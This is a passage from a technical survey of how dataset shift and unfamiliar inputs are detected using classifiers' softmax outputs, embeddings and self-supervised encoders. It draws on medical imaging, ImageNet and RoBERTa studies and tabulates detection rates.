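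In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) generated metamers by matching several networks at once. Their method adjusts the image for ten steps to match one network, then does the same for the next, and repeats the cycle 4,000 times. If each network discards different information, an image that matches all of them should be less free to differ from the original. With a set of four convolutional networks, other networks recognised late-layer metamers about 42% of the time, compared with less than 20% in most of the team's previous experiments.

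The result did not extend to transformers, a different type of network. Metamers matched to four standard transformers looked unnatural and were hard for other networks to recognise. Metamers matched to four adversarially trained transformers looked natural but were still hard for other networks to recognise. Combining networks may therefore help less when the networks share a blind spot. Lukas and colleagues tested recognition with other networks and did not repeat the trials with people.

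### What constructed images reveal about natural shifts

Metamers prove that very different inputs can have almost the same embedding. If someone replaced every image in a batch with its metamer, a test on raw pixels would detect the change immediately, while a test on the embeddings would have almost nothing to detect. The embeddings match only approximately, so a very large batch might still reveal the change. Rabanser and colleagues thought this kind of pathological case was unlikely to arise without an adversary.

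The experiments do not show that they were wrong. Gradient descent finds changes that the monitored network ignores because it searches for them among tens of thousands of pixel values. A new scanner's effects on an image, however, are unrelated to what the network ignores.

The search method also affects which ignored changes researchers find. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a search without gradients to look for changes that a network ignores. The images it found for late layers of standard networks were further from the originals than metamers are, yet other networks recognised them much more accurately. The noise-like appearance of metamers is therefore not typical of everything a network ignores. Feather and colleagues note that their procedure may not sample a network's metamers evenly.

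For natural shifts, a more useful measurement is whether one can still read a particular feature, such as the haze, from the embedding.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, provide the strongest evidence that networks keep core features they don't use. Their method, deep feature reweighting, works as follows:

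1. Train a network normally on data that contain a shortcut.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, so that the embeddings cannot change.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one on a small labelled set in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

If accuracy improves where the shortcut fails, the embedding must already have contained the core feature. To measure the improvement, Kirichenko and colleagues divided the test data into groups by label and shortcut and recorded accuracy on the worst group. In Waterbirds, for instance, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and about 95% of the training images show the bird against the matching background. The worst group consists of birds against the wrong background.

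| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

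The gains are large, especially on images. The average falls slightly because it gives most weight to the groups in which the shortcut works.

A harsher test used images with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as the shortcut, and the bottom half showed one of two harder classes, which determined the label. When the two halves agreed in every training image, the networks relied entirely on the top half and had 0% accuracy on the worst group. Even so, a linear classifier could recover the bottom half from the embedding with high accuracy when the classes were 7 and 9, or coats and dresses. It failed only when they were small photographs of cars and trucks, which are much harder to learn than digits. When 1% of the training images broke the pattern, the networks learned even the photographs well.

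This pattern fits the calculation for the haze and the mark, where a few exceptions supplied half of the remaining pressure to learn the core feature. A feature is most likely to be missing from the embedding when it is hard to learn and the shortcut predicts the label correctly on every training example.

### How far does this evidence reach?

Some of the features that models keep after training on a task were learned in pretraining. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer for Waterbirds without training the rest of the network on that dataset. It reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 92.9% when they trained the whole network on Waterbirds first. For a larger network, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. The Waterbirds result therefore shows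 mainly that further training did not erase the bird features the network had already learned. On the other datasets, training on the task improved the representation of the core feature in every model they tried. Pretraining also cannot explain the results on the two-part images, because Kirichenko and colleagues trained those networks from scratch.

On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, Izmailov and colleagues also found that many networks' embeddings predicted the person's gender less accurately after training than before. A detector built on such a classifier could need more images to notice a change in the proportion of men. But Waterbirds and a set of satellite images showed no consistent trend.

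The results for medical images are less reassuring. Izmailov and colleagues studied a classifier for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Many of the positive images show a chest drain, which is used to treat the condition, so a model can use the drain as a shortcut. Retraining the last layer often brought little improvement, and they suggest this is because the network already weighted its features correctly. But the result would be the same if the embedding lacked the information needed to do better. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on other medical data and found that it can improve results for the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to shortcuts.

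A new last layer isn't guaranteed to work well in general, either. The theory in *Freeze then Train* (2022) guarantees it only when the core feature predicts the label with less noise than the shortcut does. That condition could easily fail when the shortcut is a clear printed mark and the core feature is a faint haze.

### Softmax tests and embedding tests

Suppose the pneumonia classifier's embedding contains both the haze and the mark, but its last layer uses only the mark. A test on the softmax output would still miss the change in scanning policy, but a test on the embedding could detect it.

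Suppose one coordinate of the embedding equals $C + S$, with each feature coded as 0 or 1. Before the change, this sum is 1 in 5% of images and either 0 or 2 in the rest. After the change, it is 1 in 50%. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is 0.225. With about 400 images in each batch, a KS test would usually detect this gap, even with a Bonferroni correction for 1,024 coordinates. Other features that affect the same coordinate would make the gap smaller.

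Softmax tests will not always fail so completely. The networks trained on Waterbirds used the bird as well as the background, since they still classified about three quarters of the worst group correctly. Their outputs would probably change if birds began to appear against the wrong backgrounds. Embeddings have the clearest advantage in cases like the two-part images, where the output depended only on the shortcut.

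Successful retraining also doesn't guarantee a powerful detector. Retraining the last layer uses labels to find the direction in the embedding that contains the core feature, whereas a batch test has no labels and must detect the change among everything else that varies. Hill and colleagues found that retraining helped mainly because the new data had a better balance of groups, and that it didn't help when the balance matched the original training data. Finding the core feature therefore required examples chosen to reveal it, which an ordinary drift detector doesn't have.

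## Which representation detects which shift in a batch of inputs?

A batch test without labels may miss a shift in a feature even when the embedding contains that feature. Comparing tests on several representations of the same shifted batches can show which shifts each one detects. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis*, an extended version of their conference paper. Softmax tests best detected changes in disease prevalence, while tests on self-supervised embeddings best detected changes in patients' sex and in scanners.

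### How the comparison worked

The monitored models detected pneumonia on chest X-rays, graded breast density on mammograms, and detected diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. To create a shift, Roschewitz and colleagues drew test images in new proportions, for example with fewer women or more images from one scanner. Nearly all the images in a shifted batch were therefore of kinds also found in the reference data. The team drew 200 batches for each shift and batch size.

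They ran KS tests on the softmax output and MMD tests on last-layer embeddings from five encoders:

- the monitored model itself
- a network with random weights
- a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs
- a self-supervised network trained on ImageNet photographs
- a self-supervised network trained on the same kind of medical image as the test data

### Prevalence, sex and scanners

The table gives the detection rates that Roschewitz and colleagues report for batches of 1,000 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish dataset. The embeddings come from the network trained on ImageNet with self-supervision.

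| What changed | From | To | Softmax output, KS | Self-supervised embedding, MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with pneumonia | 4% | 20% | 100% | 65% |
| Share of women | 51% | 25% | 5% | 100% |
| Share of images from one of two scanners | 42% | 25% | 75% | 100% |

The softmax test did no better than chance at detecting the change in sex. It also detected fewer than 5% of sex shifts on a second set of chest X-rays, from the RSNA pneumonia detection dataset. Part of the reason is that when the share of women falls from 51% to 25%, only about a quarter of the batch changes from women to men, so any difference between the classifier's outputs for men and women appears at about a quarter of its full size.

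For changes in prevalence, the order reversed, and tests on the softmax output did better than tests on embeddings. Embedding tests detected fewer than half of these shifts on average across the datasets, even with 1,000 images. The softmax output discards most information unrelated to the disease, which helps when the shift is in how common the disease is.

With 250 mammography exams of four images each, softmax tests detected 25% of scanner shifts, while MMD tests detected at least 80% with every encoder except the random one. The monitored model's own embedding was among those that reached 80%, so most of the improvement in this case didn't require a second network. It came from using an earlier stage of the same network and a different test, as one would expect if the embedding contains features that the output doesn't use.

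Changes in the sex ratio were harder to detect from the monitored model's embedding. In the RSNA data, the share of women fell from 44% to 25%, and MMD missed the change even with large batches, both on this embedding and on the supervised ImageNet network. The self-supervised encoders detected 85% of sex shifts on average with 250 images, and 100% with 1,000.

Roschewitz and colleagues explain this by noting that a pneumonia model focuses on signs of pneumonia, while a self-supervised model also encodes properties such as sex and scanner type. This can't be the whole explanation, because the supervised ImageNet network had never been trained to detect pneumonia and it failed too. Independence from the monitored task was therefore not enough. The training objective seems to have mattered more, since the two ImageNet networks learned from the same photographs and differed mainly in whether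 they used labels. Training on medical images mattered less, because the self-supervised network that learned only from ordinary photographs was sometimes better than the one that learned from X-rays or mammograms.

MMD can miss a difference confined to a few directions, so the monitored model's embedding may still contain information about sex when the test misses a shift. The experiment compares combinations of an encoder and a test, and another test on the same embedding might do better.

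A reviewer of the conference paper asked whether self-supervised encoders might also fail to encode some properties of an image. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that these encoders summarise images more generally, and that they outperformed the supervised encoders on covariate shifts in every scenario. That is a good reason to prefer them, but the experiments covered only a few properties, so the encoders might still miss others.

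### Running both tests

Since the two kinds of test fail on different shifts, Roschewitz and colleagues combined them in a detector they call Duo, the first stage of a system that also names the type of shift. It works as follows:

1. Run a KS test on the softmax probability of each of the $K$ classes.
2. Run one MMD test on embeddings from the self-supervised ImageNet network.
3. Raise an alarm if the smallest of the $K + 1$ p-values is below $\alpha / (K + 1)$.

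On PadChest, with batches of 1,000 images, Duo detected nearly 100% of shifts on average over the three rows of the table, compared with 88% for the embedding test and 60% for the softmax test. Across all the datasets, its detection rate at that batch size was above 80% for nearly every shift.

The same reviewer objected that one of the single tests beat Duo in several cases. This is expected because each test inside Duo has to meet a stricter threshold. For a classifier with two classes, the threshold falls from 5% for MMD alone to 1.7%. For a simple shift in one mean, a test at 1.7% needs about a third more images than one at 5%. This small increase is worth accepting when nobody knows in advance which kind of shift will occur.

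Duo's false alarm rate was close to 5% on most datasets but somewhat higher on mammograms, where the softmax test also raised too many alarms. Roschewitz and colleagues attribute this to chance differences in small samples from unbalanced classes, but a valid test should already allow for such differences. Another possible cause is that the four images in an exam resemble one another, while a standard KS test assumes independent inputs.

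### Did the missed shifts do any harm?

Roschewitz and colleagues do not report the monitored models' accuracy on the shifted batches, so their experiments show which shifts a detector misses but not whether those shifts reduce the models' accuracy.

The design does limit how far average accuracy can fall. If a shift changes only the shares of two groups, the change in average accuracy equals the change in share multiplied by the difference in accuracy between the groups. If the pneumonia classifier were 10 percentage points less accurate for men than for women, a 26-point fall in the share of women would lower average accuracy by only 2.6 points. This limit does not apply to a shift to a scanner that is absent from the reference data, or to a change in the appearance of images within a group.

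Koch and colleagues used 130,486 retinal photographs from hospitals in California and a classifier that graded diabetic retinopathy on a five-step scale. They measured the classifier's accuracy in each group of patients. They simulated each shift by drawing the new batch entirely from one subgroup, such as women or patients with other eye diseases.

The comparison covered three detectors: a domain classifier trained on the photographs, MMD with a kernel that a neural network learned from old and new images, and KS tests on the monitored model's softmax outputs. The table gives detection rates for the first two after training on 1,000 images from the old distribution and 1,000 from the new.

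| New batch contains only | Accuracy on all patients | Accuracy on this group | Domain classifier, 100 images | Domain classifier, 500 images | Learned-kernel MMD, 100 images | Learned-kernel MMD, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | 87% | 84% | 100% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Images of merely adequate quality | 87% | 84% | 81% | 100% | 15% | 42% |
| Women | 87% | 88% | 8% | 4% | 12% | 18% |

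The softmax test also detected the shift to patients with other eye diseases every time with 100 images, clearly outperforming MMD. It did better than MMD on image quality too, but had less power than the domain classifier on most shifts.

The shift to women was the hardest to detect. The domain classifier detected it 79% of the time with batches of 500, but only after training on 30,000 images from each distribution. A clinic that takes 200 photographs a day would need five months to collect that many new images. The other two detectors never detected the shift reliably. Neither detected a shift to Latin American patients, who were already about 70% of the population. The domain classifier detected that shift almost every time after training on 2,000 images.

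The two shifts that the softmax test missed were almost harmless for this classifier. Accuracy rose by one point for women and did not change for Latin American patients. The classifier's sensitivity, the share of patients needing referral that it identified, was 66% for both groups and overall. But accuracy fell by three points on the shift to other eye diseases, which the softmax test detected easily.

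This is some evidence for monitoring the outputs, but it comes from one classifier and a handful of shifts. Koch and colleagues did not simulate a shift towards Native American patients, the group with the lowest sensitivity (50%). The test set had only 261 images from this group.

### Why MMD won in one study and lost in the other

Roschewitz and colleagues found MMD much better than softmax tests on covariate shifts, while Koch and colleagues found it worse on some of them. These results are compatible because the two studies applied MMD to different representations. Roschewitz and colleagues used fixed encoders pretrained on large image collections. Koch and colleagues trained a network to maximise the MMD between old and new images, and shrank the photographs from 512 to 96 pixels a side because the calculation otherwise needed too much memory.

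With 500 images, a domain classifier trained on images of the same reduced size detected 98% of the quality shifts, compared with 42% for MMD, so the small images were not the main problem. Koch and colleagues suspect that learning a kernel is harder than learning to classify, for which researchers have well-tested methods.

Detection also depended on the kind of shift. Other eye diseases can plausibly change a retinopathy grade, and therefore the softmax output, but a patient's sex may not. In both studies, softmax tests failed to detect changes in the proportions of male and female patients.

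Neither study compared a domain classifier with a self-supervised encoder on the same shifts, so it is unclear which is better. The results for sex can't settle this, because sex is often visible on a chest X-ray but human experts can't see it in a retinal photograph.

A detector that starts from raw images also depends on what its own network can learn. When Koch and colleagues replaced their domain classifier, a ResNet-50, with a network of four convolutional layers, the detection rate for the quality shift fell from 100% to 18% with 500 images. With ResNet-18, a standard network smaller than ResNet-50, the rate was 99%.

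### An autoencoder beside the classifier

Kore and colleagues provide a check on the idea that any encoder trained without labels will outperform the monitored model. Using 239,235 chest X-rays, they compared three MMD detectors, one using an autoencoder's embeddings, one using the outputs of a classifier for 14 findings, and one using both. To combine the representations, they normalised each, joined them into a single vector and ran one test, whereas Duo runs separate tests.

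The combined detector was usually more sensitive than the autoencoder alone, but only slightly more sensitive than the classifier's outputs alone. One likely reason is that the classifier's 14 outputs describe a patient in much more detail than the two probabilities of a pneumonia classifier. Age, for instance, is related to many findings on a chest X-ray. The autoencoder may also have been a poor choice, because its training rewards encoding whatever affects many pixels, even if that has little to do with the patient.

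A change in the patients' sex was again hard to detect when Kore and colleagues replaced part of an ordinary sample with images of men only. With 500 images, the combined detector's p-value never fell below 0.1, even when images of men replaced half of the sample. With 4,000 images, it fell below 0.05 once they replaced 40%. If half of the patients were men to begin with, replacing 40% would raise the share of men to 70%. Roschewitz and colleagues detected changes of roughly this size with a few hundred images and a different self-supervised encoder, though on other data.

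Sensitivity also varied between age groups. The combined detector detected the shift when patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the sample, but patients over 65 had to replace 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference, but the groups' original shares of the sample account for part of it. Young adults were only 6% of patients, so replacing 5% of the sample with them raised their share by about 5 percentage points. Patients over 65 were already 62%, so replacing 30% raised their share by only about 11 points. The remaining difference suggests that young adults' X-rays are more distinctive.

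Most of these shifts barely changed the classifier's average AUROC, but averages can hide drops in performance. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the average measures changed by less than 3%, while results for individual diseases changed more.

### Measuring detection and harm together

Badea and colleagues altered chest X-rays in ten ways, such as blurring, rotating or adding noise, each at three strengths, and measured the resulting harm. They ran MMD on a network's logits for five diseases and on the same network's embedding, which they first reduced to 64 principal components. With 200 images in each batch, the embedding test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the logit test in 52%.

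The logit test detected 45% of the mildest alterations and 55% of the strongest, so the kind of alteration seems to have mattered more than its strength. In a typical case, about 87% of the squared change in the embeddings lay in directions that have no effect on the five logits. The remaining 13% is still far more than the roughly 0.5% expected from a change in a random direction. This gives some support to Rabanser and colleagues' guess that few shifts leave the classifier's outputs completely unaffected, although these alterations were artificial, not real changes of scanner.

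As an extreme case, Badea and colleagues moved the embeddings along directions that the last layer maps to zero, which left the classifier's outputs the same to within rounding error. The embedding test detected all six of these changes and the logit test detected none. The embedding test's alarms were correct about the embeddings but did not indicate any loss of accuracy.

The embedding test also detected none of six changes when the movement lay outside the 64 principal components. This matters for DriftLens and other detectors that compress embeddings before testing them.

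The logit test can also be more sensitive than the embedding test. In two further networks, Badea and colleagues made the smallest change to the embedding that would shift every logit by a fixed amount. The logit test detected four of the six shifts. The embedding test detected none, because the change was too small compared with the embedding's other variation.

Badea and colleagues tested whether the size of a detected change predicts the damage. For each signal, they fitted a simple regression on nine kinds of alteration in one network, then used it to predict the damage from the tenth kind in another network. They measured damage mainly by the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. The table gives the prediction error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average damage, so values below 1 are better than that guess.

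| Signal | Increase in Brier score | Loss of AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, change in mean | 1.04 | 0.60 |
| Embedding, MMD | 1.11 | 0.57 |
| Probabilities, change in mean | 0.46 | 1.63 |
| Probabilities, MMD | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Raw pixels, change in mean | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The output probabilities were clearly a better guide to the Brier score than the embedding, which was no better than guessing the average. This is partly because the Brier score is a function of the probabilities. For AUROC, the choice of statistic mattered more than the choice of representation. MMD on the embedding was the best signal, but MMD on the probabilities was almost as good. The AUROC comparison was exploratory, and the two main classifiers reached an AUROC of only about 0.72 on the unaltered images, so the ranking might differ with better classifiers.

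### Evidence from outside medicine

Direct comparisons in other fields are less complete. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* trained similar domain classifiers on raw inputs, predictions and Shapley values, using census data on income. This compares representations more cleanly than changing the encoder and the test together. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* compares how different software libraries implement the same tests, but only on the monitored model's own embeddings.

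For tabular data, a representation from outside the monitored model can track loss of accuracy well. *TabMF* (2026) uses a foundation model to turn each dataset into a single embedding, then measures the distance between the embeddings of the old and new datasets. Across nine prediction tasks, this distance had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the published average loss of accuracy. The best existing method reached 0.85, but with only nine tasks the difference could easily be due to chance. *TabMF* ranks shifts by size but does not test whether a particular batch has shifted.

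Results for models that process code are less encouraging. *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026) finds that a shift can severely reduce accuracy and still be hard to detect. On classification tasks, no signal reached an AUROC of 0.59 when the structure of the programs' syntax trees changed. That figure is for single inputs, and a batch test could do better. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.59 corresponds to a difference in mean score of about 0.32 standard deviations, which a test on the mean would usually detect with about 150 programs per batch.

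## How do the representations compare at flagging single inputs?

Features that a model encodes only weakly are a bigger problem for single-input scores than for batch tests. In experiments on images and text, scores computed from a fine-tuned classifier's embeddings often failed to flag inputs from entirely different domains. The same scores computed from a pretrained network without fine-tuning flagged most of these inputs but were worse at detecting new classes within the familiar domain.

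### Dogs that look like cats

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The network classified 95% of test images correctly. But the Mahalanobis distance separated images of dogs from images of the three training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

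A plot of the embeddings showed the dogs overlapping almost entirely with the cats. The network could recognise the cats in this training set by any feature that distinguishes furry animals from vehicles, so training did not require it to learn how cats differ from dogs. In a similar experiment, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified many dogs as trucks, with the same confidence as for real trucks.

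Classifiers with two or three classes are an extreme case. A network that distinguishes a thousand kinds of object needs many more features, and some of them will probably also respond to an unfamiliar object.

### How much of the error is in the embedding?

A score can fail because the embedding lacks the necessary information or because the score makes poor use of it. Li and colleagues tried to separate these causes with what they call an oracle:

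1. Collect a classifier's embeddings of familiar images and of images from one unfamiliar dataset.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. This is information a real detector never has, because nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.
3. Measure the linear classifier's AUROC on held-out images from both sets.
4. Treat the shortfall from a perfect AUROC of 1 as error that no score on those embeddings can remove.

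They applied this to four ImageNet classifiers and three unfamiliar datasets: photographs of textures, photographs of plants and animals, and ImageNet-OOD, a set of objects outside the thousand ImageNet classes. On the harder datasets, even the oracle could not separate familiar from unfamiliar images cleanly. Its error fell slowly as networks grew. The largest network, a version of DINOv2 (a self-supervised encoder trained on a huge collection of internet images), still had an oracle error above 5% on ImageNet-OOD.

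This error isn't necessarily irreducible, because the oracle is linear and a nonlinear detector can sometimes do better. Suppose an embedding is a single number, the two familiar classes lie at −1 and 1, and unfamiliar inputs lie at 0. A linear classifier can't separate the unfamiliar inputs from the rest, and its AUROC is 0.5. The distance to the nearest class mean separates them perfectly. Such arrangements may be common, since unfamiliar inputs often land between the class clusters of a fine-tuned network. The oracle can also make detection look easier than it is in practice, because it trains on examples of the exact shift it has to detect. Its performance is best read as an estimate of how much information is easily available.

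The second cause of error, irrelevant coordinates, was often just as important. These can weaken a single-input score, as they do a batch test, and the Mahalanobis distance includes all of them. Suppose the coordinates of an embedding are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an unfamiliar input differs from familiar ones by three standard deviations in one coordinate. The table gives the AUROC of the squared distance from the mean.

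| Coordinates used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Only the one that differs | 0.97 |
| 32 | 0.76 |
| 1,024 | 0.56 |

To measure this loss in real networks, Li and colleagues computed principal components from familiar and unfamiliar images together, and kept the number of components that gave the best Mahalanobis score. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the ordinary Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

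The best directions again depended on the shift. Choosing 32 components that suited ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those images but worsened detection of textures, plants and animals. A developer who doesn't know which shift will occur therefore cannot choose the best directions in advance, even if the embedding contains all the necessary information.

### Uncertainty about the class

Scores computed from the softmax output or the logits lack any information that is missing from the embedding. They also measure how unsure the model is about which class to choose, rather than how unfamiliar the input is. An X-ray with a very faint haze can be hard to classify even if the hospital sees such images every day, and a photograph of a knee might resemble one class strongly enough that the model gives a confident diagnosis.

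Li and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers can be unsure about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Some ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so the classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. Softmax and logit scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The classifiers were also so confident about pictures of striped textures that all the scores did about as well as chance at detecting them. Across 14 models and the three unfamiliar datasets, a maximum softmax threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones.

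They found a similar failure in BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the sentences came from image captions instead of the mixed sources it had trained on, four output-based scores had an FPR@95 of 95% or slightly more, no better than guessing. The failure is less serious than it sounds because the captions pose the same task with the same three possible answers, and a model that still answers correctly has good reason to be confident.

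Bayesian methods and ensembles measure how much plausible models disagree, with the aim of improving on a single model's confidence. But plausible models disagree less as training data grow. When Li and colleagues fitted a Bayesian last layer on frozen embeddings, more training data worsened detection until it approached that of an ordinary last layer. Adding the Mahalanobis and softmax scores together helped some models detect textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two datasets.

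### Other domains and new classes

A hospital's X-ray classifier can receive two kinds of unfamiliar image. One comes from another domain, such as a street photograph sent by mistake. The other comes from the same domain but shows a class absent from training, such as a new disease. Yang and colleagues measure detection of each kind separately in their Domain Bench experiments, which accompany their theorem on domain feature collapse.

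The benchmark has 11 datasets, each from a single domain, such as colon tissue, satellite images, butterflies, playing cards, food or yoga poses. For each dataset, Yang and colleagues withheld a random third of the classes, trained on the rest, and used the withheld classes as unfamiliar images from the same domain. For images from other domains, they used digits, street numbers, textures, everyday photographs and chest X-rays. They repeated this with five random choices of classes.

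They compared classifiers with DINOv2 in its original form, using the nearest-neighbour score on its embeddings. They also built a two-stage detector, which they call domain filtering:

1. Compute the distance from the new image to its 50th nearest neighbour among the training images, using the embeddings of the original DINOv2.
2. If this distance is larger than it is for 99% of the training images, flag the image as unfamiliar.
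3. Otherwise, pass it to an ordinary score on the fine-tuned classifier's embeddings or outputs.

The table gives the average FPR@95 over ten of the datasets. Yang and colleagues leave out the eleventh, a set of rock photographs, because the filter works poorly on it. They write that the familiar images the filter rejects set a floor on its false-positive rate, which implies that they count unfamiliar images as the positives. FPR@95 would then be the share of familiar images a detector must flag to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. Guessing still gives 95%, and lower is still better.

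| Network | Score | Other domains | New classes, same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DINOv2 | Nearest neighbour | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2 | Nearest neighbour | 25.4% | 61.9% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | Maximum softmax | 38.9% | 61.8% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | Mahalanobis | 16.2% | 59.9% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | Nearest neighbour | 25.8% | 64.4% |
| Filter, then fine-tuned ResNet-50 | Nearest neighbour | 2.5% | 64.3% |

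The first two rows differ only in fine-tuning, so they give the most informative comparison. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on a single domain raised its FPR@95 on other domains from 0.9% to 25.4%. It also lowered the rate for new classes from 79.7% to 61.9%, because the network had learned features that distinguish classes within the domain. The comparison with the ResNet is less controlled, because the ResNet trained on images 64 pixels wide and DINOv2 on images 224 pixels wide.

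But fine-tuning did not erase all information about the domain. An FPR@95 of 25.4% is far better than guessing, and the Mahalanobis score did even better on the ResNet's embeddings. On colon tissue, the average FPR@95 over other domains was 53% for the softmax score and 12.5% for the Mahalanobis score. (The paper's abstract gives the 53% figure for MNIST digits, but the detailed results give 38% for MNIST alone.) A developer who can't run a second network could therefore remove much of the error by replacing the softmax score with an embedding score.

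The results also varied with the type of unfamiliar image. For the colon classifier, the softmax score had an FPR@95 of 3.3% on chest X-rays and 96.1% on textures. For the satellite classifier, the same score's FPR@95 was slightly higher on other domains, such as street numbers (49.8%), than on unseen kinds of land (41.3%), though a person would find the street numbers much easier to reject.

Domain filtering combines the strengths of the two networks. It cut the ResNet's nearest-neighbour error on other domains by about 90% and barely changed its results for new classes. But the benefit depends on the second-stage score. With the Mahalanobis score, the ResNet's FPR@95 on other domains fell only from 16.2% to 11.8%.

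The filter also needs training images that lie close together. The rock photographs include close-ups, whole rock formations and what seems to be a marble countertop, and these outliers raise the threshold so far that images from other domains pass. With the nearest-neighbour score, filtering lowered the FPR@95 only from 61.8% to 52.5%. Setting the threshold at 98% of the training images instead of 99% lowered it to 27.9%, but also rejected more familiar images. The original DINOv2 reached 6.6% on the same task without the filter's fixed threshold, so its embeddings contained the necessary information.

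None of the detectors was good at finding new classes. Even in the best result in the table, catching 95% of images from new classes meant also flagging about 60% of familiar images. A hospital that relied on such a score to notice a new disease would either miss many cases or send its radiologists too many false alarms.

### The same trade in text

*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) found the same trade-off in RoBERTa, a language model that developers usually fine-tune for a particular task. The paper applied the Mahalanobis score to RoBERTa's embeddings before and after fine-tuning with several training methods. The table gives the FPR@95 before fine-tuning and the best result after it, counting familiar texts as positives.

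| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a reasoning test | 0% | 24.8% |
| Long film reviews | Short film reviews | 0.4% | 61.8% |
| News on some topics | News on other topics | 93.9% | 46.7% |

Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa's embeddings placed all the texts from one source in a single cluster, well away from texts from other sources. That makes texts from a new source easy to detect, but texts on a new topic from the old source fall inside the existing cluster. Fine-tuning split that cluster into one per class. Texts from other sources then landed between the class clusters, where they are harder to detect with a distance score.

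Detection got worse as training continued. In one case, the AUROC for detecting texts from another source fell from 0.955 after one pass through the training data to 0.919 after ten. Freezing the network and training only a classification layer would preserve the original embeddings, but a classifier trained this way reached only 61% accuracy after 100 passes, compared with 86% after ten passes when the whole network was trained.

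*Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) examines which features disappear during fine-tuning. As RoBERTa learned to classify short film reviews as positive or negative, simple classifiers became worse at telling from its embeddings how long a text was and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Detection of long reviews declined at the same time.

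The short reviews average 19 tokens (words or parts of words) and the long ones 230, so a program that counted words would separate them almost perfectly. RoBERTa's near-perfect scores before fine-tuning therefore partly reflect how easy some of these tests are. But the example also shows that a detector can lose the ability to detect a very large change when the changed feature doesn't help with the task.

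The two measures declined together, but this is only a correlation. Chen and colleagues provided some support for a causal link by fine-tuning in three ways intended to preserve the original features. All three improved detection of texts from other sources, though detection remained well below the original network's.

They then combined the two networks in a score called GNOME. It computes one Mahalanobis distance from the original network's embeddings, $d_{\text{pre}}$, and another from the fine-tuned network's, $d_{\text{ft}}$. It puts them on the same scale and averages them:

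$$s(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d_{\text{pre}}(x) - \mu_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\text{pre}}} + \frac{d_{\text{ft}}(x) - \mu_{\text{ft}}}{\sigma_{\text{ft}}}\right).$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each distance on held-out familiar texts. Without this scaling, the network with the larger distances would dominate the average. The next table gives the FPR@95 for four tests where the task stayed the same but the texts came from another source, and four where the texts belonged to new classes.

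| Detector | Other sources | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| Fine-tuned network | 81.0% | 33.9% |
| Five fine-tuned networks | 80.6% | 30.1% |
| GNOME | 36.9% | 36.1% |

GNOME was slightly worse than the better network in each column but avoided the large failures of both. The control in the third row, which summed the scores of five separately fine-tuned networks, required more computation than GNOME and barely improved detection of texts from other sources. The five networks had trained on the same task and apparently lost similar features, so a second detector helped only when it had been trained differently.

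The version of RoBERTa in these experiments has about 110 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and it is unclear how large the same trade-off is in today's language models. Increasing size alone may not remove it. With a version of RoBERTa about three times as large, the original network's FPR@95 on other sources rose from 29.9% to 58.7%, though this was still lower than the fine-tuned network's 83.3%.

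### When the unfamiliar input contains the shortcut

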